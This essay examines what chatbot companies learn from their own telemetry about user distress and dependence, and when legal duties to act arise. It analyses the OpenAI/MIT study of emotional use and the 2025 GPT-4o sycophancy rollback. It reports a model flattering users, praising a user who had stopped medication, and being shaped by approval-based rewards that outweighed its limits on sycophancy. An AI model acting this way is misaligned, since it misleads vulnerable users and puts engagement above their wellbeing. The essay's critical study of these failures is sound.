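# What an AI company knows internally about user harm and when it must act

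## What a chatbot company can see and what counts as knowing

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for homework, code and office work, and also to talk about loneliness, illness and thoughts of suicide. The company behind a chatbot automatically collects data about how people use it, called telemetry, which includes what users type. The company can therefore measure signs of distress and emotional dependence, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Since 2025 several families and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI over deaths. Much of the argument in those suits is about what the company knew from its own records and what it then owed to whom.

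Suppose software at a chatbot company flags a user's messages, night after night, as signs of a suicidal crisis, and the flags go into a database that nobody opens. Has the company learned anything, and must it act? The example is simplified but plausible. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm describes automated systems that detect such messages and show the user a banner with helpline details, and it mentions no employee involved between those two steps. Anthropic has separate internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as user reports or third-party referrals.

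### Where the information comes from

The marks in the example come from a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, usually with a confidence score. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes the classifier on Claude.ai as a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. It flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. Flagging both is sensible when the only consequence is a banner, which does a novelist no harm, but it means that a flag in the log shows that suicide came up, not necessarily that the user is in danger. Classifiers also miss things. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company uses classifiers to block bad replies automatically, but that some got through because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

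It also matters whether a flag applies to a message, a conversation, a series of conversations or an account. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) distinguish these levels in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. A program that scores one message at a time cannot detect a slow decline over a month unless someone combines the scores by account.

Companies also take samples of conversations and have a second model grade the chatbot's replies. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies, then estimates how often replies in live use fall short of them. The company learns how its model behaves, judged by its own definition of good behavior. That definition is less settled than it looks, since clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of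 the time.

Tests before release also measure a model's conduct, but under deliberately difficult conditions. OpenAI picks cases likely to make the model fail, so the failure rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. But a company can learn about a weakness from such a test before anyone gets hurt. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. After a result like that, a company would have trouble claiming that the older model's weakness surprised it.

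None of these instruments records what happened to the user afterwards. Complaints sometimes do, since a parent or spouse may write in to describe it, but the few people who complain are not typical of all users. In commissioned studies, researchers can follow people for weeks and ask how they are. A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others the old one, can isolate the effect of a change, but only on what the company chose to measure. Often that is the return rate, the share of users who come back. People come back to products that help them and also to products they have become dependent on, so a rise in the return rate could reflect either. (OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks.) Staff warnings may be worth very little as statistics, but they matter because they show that a particular person has looked at the data, drawn a conclusion and told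 a colleague.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that get flagged. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If 100 of a chatbot's million users are in crisis, a classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will also flag 9,999 people who are not in crisis. Its recall, the share of people in crisis it catches, is 99%, but its precision, the share of flagged people who are in crisis, is about 1%. The company can raise precision by requiring a higher score before it flags anyone, but it will then miss more of the people in crisis. How much precision it needs depends on what it plans to do next, since 1% is enough for showing a banner but far too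 low for sending the police.

The same numbers make the total hard to estimate. Suppose the company believes its false alarm rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%. It sees about 1,000 more flags than it expected and concludes that about 1,100 users are in crisis, eleven times the true number. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own figures. If nobody opens the database to read conversations, the company cannot learn its error rates. People would have to read unflagged conversations too, and in this example they would have to read about a million of them to find the single missed case.

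### One person, many people, and the cause

A flag is a claim about one person, and such claims are unreliable even when experts make them. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that nobody can predict with any certainty whether a given person will attempt suicide. They quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years. People also move toward crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation. The strongest predictor is past behavior, above all earlier attempts, and most AI systems can't access that history.

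A company can be far surer about its users as a whole than about any one of them. If it has enough users, it can be practically certain that some are in danger tonight without being able to name one. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in distress are this kind of knowledge. A company can use it to decide on staffing, warnings and product changes that reach everybody, but not to decide whom to call.

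Neither kind of knowledge shows that the chatbot makes anyone worse. Distressed people may simply seek out a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night. OpenAI has made a similar argument about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that he had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot did not cause his death. To know whether a chatbot caused harm, a company needs a comparison, such as an A/B test that measures wellbeing, or a close reading of what the chatbot told a particular person. This is the hardest of the three kinds of knowledge to get, and a company that never runs the comparison will not have it.

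In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favor of parallel state cases. He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew of, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Showing that a company knew its product posed a general risk may therefore not be enough.

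### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, conscious disregard

Actual knowledge is what people in the company knew, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats the company as knowing because it should have found out. Plaintiffs usually plead both. In one suit that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarized, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had actual and constructive knowledge that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to substitute the chatbot for human support, and that the company failed to warn of "known or knowable" dangers of dependency. In separate litigation over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

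US consumer product law defines constructive knowledge unusually clearly, though it was written for products like kites and power tools, so it is only an analogy for chatbots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* (2013), a rule that dates from 1978, treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints. The rule also counts what a "reasonably expeditious investigation" would have found, so a firm cannot defend itself by saying it never looked if a careful firm would have.

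Conscious disregard, which means knowing of a danger and going ahead anyway, is worse than either. In California it can lead to punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are awarded on top of the victim's compensation. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases normally require. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the guilty state of mind, or must have authorized or ratified the conduct. So it can matter a great deal how far up the company a staff warning went. An analyst's memo that reached only the analyst's manager may help to prove negligence but not be enough for punitive damages.

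### When does a company know what its machines record?

The law usually decides what a company knows through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at Iowa, explains in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* that this doctrine defines a corporation's mental states in terms of its employees' mental states. Some jurisdictions add a collective knowledge doctrine, which lets prosecutors pool what all the employees know instead of having to find one person who knew everything. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* calls this approach "ham-handed", and *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives an example of how it can go wrong. An employee at a tax preparer files a return without realizing that it contains false information, while a colleague who knew is out sick. Under the broad version of the doctrine, a court could convict the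 firm, although nobody did anything dishonest.

The unread score is a hard case because both doctrines start from people who know something. Pooling what the staff know adds nothing if none of them has seen the score. The product safety rule has the same problem, at least at first. It treats a firm as having information once it reaches an official or employee who could be expected to be "capable of appreciating the significance of the information", and a score stored only in a database has not reached anyone.

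Diamantis has proposed two ways around this. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) would treat an algorithm as an employee for liability purposes if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. A crisis classifier probably qualifies. Both are proposals, not existing law, and the first seems too broad for chatbots if taken literally, because a company would then count as knowing every sentence its users ever typed. *Information About Data* also describes a practical difficulty, since firms have to translate data and pass it on internally before anyone can be said to know what the firm is doing with it.

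Constructive knowledge looks like the more promising route, because it depends on whether a careful company would have read the flags. A company that built a detector for suicidal crisis will struggle to argue that it had no reason to think the output important. It can argue that most flags are false, that there are far too many to read, and that users do not want strangers reading their chats. The last point has some force. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that reviewers at outside companies read millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

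What the company knows may also depend on which flags it sends to human reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it sent conversations about plans to harm others to human reviewers, and described no such review for self-harm. The Raine family's complaint alleges that the company could flag messages for human review and chose not to in conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has since announced, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that adults may name someone for the company to alert if they seem at risk. Software raises the flag, and trained staff then review the situation, with a target of under one hour, before any alert goes out, so from that review onward a person at the company knows. Two users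 could therefore type identical messages and the company would have actual knowledge about one and perhaps not the other, because only one of them had switched on an optional feature.

### To investigate, to disclose, to change the product

Knowledge matters legally because duties depend on it. Three such duties are at issue in the chatbot cases, and the product safety rules show how they can arise at different levels of certainty.

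The duty to investigate has the lowest threshold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) says a firm must study and evaluate complaints, test reports, expert reports, scientific studies, lawsuits and reports of injury, though none of these automatically obliges it to report. For a chatbot company, the equivalent would be to read a sample of flagged conversations, group flags by account, or run a comparison that could show whether the chatbot caused harm.

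The duty to disclose comes next and applies well before a firm has proof. A firm must tell the Commission immediately once its information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even when no final determination is possible, and it should not wait for the injury to happen. It may also owe a warning to users and to the public, whom the Commission can order it to notify. Warning relatives or the police is more difficult because it exposes a particular person's private conversation. Clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient poses an imminent risk, but they have structured assessments and enforceable legal boundaries that chatbot companies lack. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to others to law enforcement but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Sharma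 (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied a duty to warn police to an AI company. Jung (2026), a lawyer writing in the Korean outlet iNews24, points out that a case can fall below the company's threshold for calling the police and still meet the legal one.

The duty to change the product has the highest threshold. The Commission can order a firm to choose between repair, replacement and refund, but only for a "substantial product hazard", and a reportable risk does not automatically qualify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. A company deciding whether to alter its chatbot faces much the same choice, but it can often produce the missing evidence itself.

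Some dangerous features are also what makes a product good. The Commission gives the examples of a knife, whose sharp blade is not a defect because a knife needs one, and a kite made of electrically conductive material, which is defective even though the material makes it beautiful. A chatbot's warmth could be like the blade or like the kite's material. Anthropic tested whether its models could correct course in old conversations where an earlier model may have been sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with the user instead of being truthful. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, but Anthropic found that its pushback could feel excessive to users. Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. A company with such a result knows that it could make the model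 safer in this respect, and roughly what users would lose. Whether it must do so depends on how much harm the warmth causes, which the test did not measure.

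## The OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use

OpenAI first studied ChatGPT's effect on its users' emotional well-being in 2024, but some of its staff had been worried about it since 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Outside developers could already use the company's language model to build products such as Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend. Many users fell in love with theirs, and use boomed during the pandemic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe what followed inside OpenAI in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

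When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and some others thought it risky, while their opponents said that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

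The ban dealt with only part of the problem, because a companion app can foster dependence, and a model can give dangerous advice about eating, without any erotic content. The argument that adults should be free to choose deserves some respect, but it is strongest for adults who know what they are choosing, and Replika's users did not have Krueger's test results.

Krueger later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." This is nearly the distinction between constructive and actual knowledge. The remark is limited evidence because it is a recollection, and the debate concerned an earlier model inside another company's app. The memos and Slack messages would be better evidence because they would show who wrote what, when, and to whom.

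### What the classifiers found in live use

Advanced voice mode, a feature that let people talk to ChatGPT aloud and hear it sigh and pause for breath, led to the 2024 study. Outside testers with early access told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. A group of OpenAI safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab on the study, which one of the researchers described to the Times as "going into the darkness". OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

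*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's half of the work. The researchers built 25 classifiers, each of which prompts a language model with a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name like "honey" or whether the user seems distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. The model answers yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers run first and look for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and issues of self-esteem. The other 20 run only when a related broad classifier is positive, which saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion. The program stores the labels with the user's internal ID, but not the text. OpenAI ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

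That privacy meant nobody could check the labels against the conversations. Phang and colleagues had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples beforehand, and they present the output as descriptive statistics about users' habits, not as a precise account of any one chat. They had one cross-check, a survey that about 400 of the users had also answered. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

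The team compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", people who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over the months, most people's rates held steady or fell, but a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the rise.

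In mid-November 2024 a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did, including 1,743 power users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Only a minority in either group saw ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to, and they were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. People chose whether to answer. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started out on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the people most attached to talking to ChatGPT.

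### The month-long trial

The other half was a randomized trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that later differences between the groups can be attributed to what each group received. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report it in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. They gave each participant a special ChatGPT account, told them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who completed the study.

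Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. Each also had one of three kinds of conversation: personal, such as discussing a treasured memory; practical, such as discussing budgeting; or one with no set topic. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socializing with family and friends, emotional dependence, and problematic use, which means signs of addiction such as withdrawal and loss of control. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the trial cannot show whether either changed before then.

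On average, participants were less lonely and socialized less at the end of the month. Neither result is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and both changes might have happened anyway.

The researchers had suspected that a humanlike voice would make people more emotionally involved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice made no difference, which is a fair summary, though the results were more mixed. With time of use held constant, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text. The advantage faded as use went up, and long use of the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use. Holding time constant is also reliable only if the version of the chatbot did not affect how long people used it. It may have, since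 the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task.

Time of use mattered more. People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier at the end and socialized less. The heaviest users socialized less as the month went on, and their scores for dependence and problematic use rose. The correlation between time of use and the change in socializing was −0.217, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so time of use statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

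Even the "heavy" users in the trial also used the chatbot far less than the people in the Times investigation, who came back for many hours a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the most avid averaged less than 28.

### Why heavy use does not show cause

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot and a task, but participants chose how long to keep talking. The trial's evidence on heavy use is therefore observational, although its questionnaires were good.

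When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned trial participants to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. Yet in a preliminary look at about 400,000 live conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. Anyone who had only that telemetry might well have wrongly blamed voice. Phang and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people who want emotional contact choose voice. Such people may also choose to talk for longer.

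Starting the trial with weaker social ties does not explain why the heavy users' socializing fell. People who began with weaker ties did use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), but they tended to gain ties over the month, perhaps only because extreme scores tend to drift back toward the average. An event during the month could explain the fall. For example, a person who goes through a breakup in week two may see fewer friends and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either one causing the other.

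To show what effect heavy use has, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot. They could recruit people who already talk to it for four hours a day and set a daily limit for a randomly chosen half, since they could not reasonably tell lonely people to start using it that much. The trial should run for longer than 28 days and include some people who use no chatbot.

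OpenAI is well placed to run such a trial, with consent. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should opt in to it. The rule is decent, but it oddly means that OpenAI must recruit volunteers to find out whether a change makes users worse off, while it can find out whether the change brings them back through ordinary testing on users, as it did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

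### Later trials

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It had one group give up AI for 14 days and a control group for one day. Meta had tried a similar design on Facebook users years earlier. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028), and the gap in social interaction between the groups widened over time. This is better evidence of cause than anything in the 2025 papers, but it is still modest because the effect on loneliness is small, participants knew which group they were in, and giving up AI altogether is different from cutting back a heavy habit of emotional conversation.

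Trials that give people a chatbot, instead of taking one away, have found less effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who used a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. This result is a reason not to credit ChatGPT with the drop in loneliness in the MIT trial.

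Longer studies do find a link with harm, but their participants again chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused the harm. 404 Media reports on one that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked higher chatbot use with more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used a companion chatbot more intensely later had lower well-being. Spending less time with others in person explained a small part of this, with an effect of −0.02 compared with −0.11 for everything else. The evidence that chatbots make ordinary users a little lonelier is stronger than it was in 2025, but nobody has yet run a trial that would answer the question for the heaviest users.

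### What OpenAI knew in March 2025

OpenAI and MIT published their results on March 21, 2025. By then OpenAI knew that a small group of users treated ChatGPT as a friend, and that the heaviest users tended to be more dependent on it and to see less of other people. Its own researchers had drawn these conclusions, so OpenAI had actual knowledge of them, regardless of whether information held only in a company's systems counts as knowledge. OpenAI did not know whether ChatGPT had caused any of these patterns. The study did not measure suicidal crises or delusions, and it excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

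The study also did not estimate how many users were dependent, because power users do not represent all users. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, and even one in 10,000 of them would be 40,000 people.

OpenAI also had a working tool that could label millions of conversations and follow the same accounts for months. Yet according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not searching conversations that spring for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. In drug safety, the finding about heavy use would probably have counted as a safety signal, which is information about a possible link between a product and a harm that is strong enough to need investigation. Long hours might make people worse or might only be more common among people who were already struggling,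 but in either case OpenAI could have used them to decide where to look for distress.

OpenAI disclosed more than US product safety rules would probably have required on these results alone, since a weak correlation with seeing less of one's friends falls well short of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. It published the results, described the study's limits, and released the classifier prompts for others to use. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, a list of press coverage, includes a Vice headline saying that people who use ChatGPT too much are becoming "emotionally addicted", which is more than the study showed.

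The publication was much weaker as a warning to users. The joint announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists first among its findings that emotional engagement is rare. The general finding that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes gets one sentence, in the fifth of six points, and the announcement advises against generalizing the results. The caution about cause was right. But people who spent hours a day with ChatGPT would have learned any of this only if they came across a research post or a news story. The announcement mentions no message to them inside the product, although OpenAI could have identified them by their hours of use.

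## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI and MIT's study left open whether the chatbot itself made people worse. Five weeks after publishing it, in April, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Before the release, OpenAI had seen usage rise in a test of the new version and had heard from its own staff that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated May 2, gives the company's account. A New York Times investigation published in November adds employees' recollections.

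### From the March emails to the rollback

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behavior "on our radar". In late March OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to a version known internally as GG.

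For the next update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH seemed off.

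OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman said on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon began mocking it. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other exchanges were more alarming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

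By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough evidence of the problem to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version, GG, which took about 24 hours.

### How the ratings outweighed the brake on flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the training program scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's character.

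The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. The switch comes at about 29%, so a team could raise the weight of approval several times without seeing harm, and then make the model flatter users with one more small increase. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its account fits this pattern. The changes to feedback, memory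 and training data had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thinks that combining them may have made the model flatter users.

But user approval had shaped GPT-4o long before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI had come to rely on it. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to the story, early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Daily use also jumped, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them.

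### Why a returning user proves so little

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." Usefulness is one possible explanation for a higher return rate. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 users return on a given day with the old version and 520 with the new one. The extra 20 may all be getting better help with their spreadsheets. Or 15 of them may be, while the other five feel compelled to return because they have come to believe that the chatbot has revealed a secret mission to them. The count is 520 in both cases, and the five people in trouble make the new version look better. A larger test would measure the increase more precisely, but it would not show why the extra users returned.

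The ratings had a different weakness. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also looked at such clicks, among other results, in its A/B tests. A model trained to get approval will naturally do well on a test that measures approval. People also rate a reply when they read it, before they act on it, such as by quitting a job or stopping a medicine. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

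To tell benefit from dependence, OpenAI could have graded replies to both groups for sycophancy, or asked users some weeks later about their sleep, work and friends. It could also have looked separately at the few people whose hours of use had risen most, since their change would barely show in an average.

### How clearly had staff warned?

The two accounts differ most on how specific the internal objections were. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

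Both versions could be true. OpenAI also says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the Slack channel may have held those discussions while the formal test reports on HH never used the word. Neither account is ideal evidence. OpenAI wrote its own within a week and had an interest in downplaying the warning. The employees spoke months later, some anonymously, after families had begun to sue. The Slack messages would settle most of the question. If the team said only that HH felt off, OpenAI had a reason to look further, which points toward constructive knowledge. If the team named sycophancy before the release, OpenAI had actual knowledge of the defect, though not of harm to any user.

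Other parts of the company had other relevant information. Executives had the March emails. Researchers had found that the heaviest users tended to be more dependent, and were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but OpenAI had not included that work in its release process. Its safety tests before release dealt mostly with malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior forbade sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The investigations team was not yet looking for distress. The product team had the return rate, which favored release.

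A court that pooled all this could find that OpenAI knew a good deal. It is less clear which individuals knew enough to stop the release. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who approved it over the testers' doubts. Georgetown Law listed that question as open in July 2025. The answer could affect punitive damages in California.

### When a hunch should stop a release

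OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results because of "subjective flags". Described that way, the launch sounds reasonable, because testers almost always dislike something and a company that gave each of them a veto would release very little. Staff may also have different tastes from users. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August, many users complained that it was cold.

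But nobody had measured flattery, so the good results were not evidence against the complaint that there was too much of it. A company warned about something its metrics do not cover should at least pause the release until someone has checked, and this check would have taken little work. Suppose that one reply in ten was sycophantic under the old model and two in ten under the new one. If graders read 400 replies from each, the expected gap would be four standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. Waiting would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, while a mistake could affect many of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not undo what people had done over the weekend on the new one's advice.

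The decision is harder when a tester can say only that a model feels wrong. The company could ask for the conversations that prompted the feeling and have others read them, or test the model with a small group for longer. If neither step supports the tester's concern, the company probably should not delay the release.

### The restored version

GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to roll back to a version before GG because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI said publicly that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior". This was true compared with HH, but OpenAI's statement did not mention that Altman thought GG was too sycophantic as well.

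This decision seems harder to defend than the launch. Before the launch, OpenAI had good numbers and, by its own account, only a vague warning. Within days of the launch, its teams had identified both the defect and its cause, yet OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, which had a milder form of the same defect. In OpenAI's favor, it said it was testing fixes, and it did not yet have a finished test that could measure how much milder GG's defect was. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

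### The promise and what followed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including problems of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical essay, finds no specific commitment to avoid repeating the mistake. That seems unfair, because the promise covers this case, though OpenAI set no threshold and named nobody with the power to block a launch. The essay's stronger objection is that OpenAI tests for particular failures, so catching an unfamiliar one will again depend on somebody's hunch.

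OpenAI later added the missing tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. So by then, OpenAI's A/B tests could detect the fault they had missed in April. In October, the company also created a test set for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

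The promise, though, covered what OpenAI would do when such tests conflicted with its growth figures, and they soon did. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), by a columnist who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", the middle of three levels of urgency at OpenAI. The company had also declared one in the spring, over sycophancy, Schechner and colleagues report. Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

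In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". His memo asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Also in December, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay the GPT-5.2 model. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve it, which is different from warning that its behavior was unsafe.

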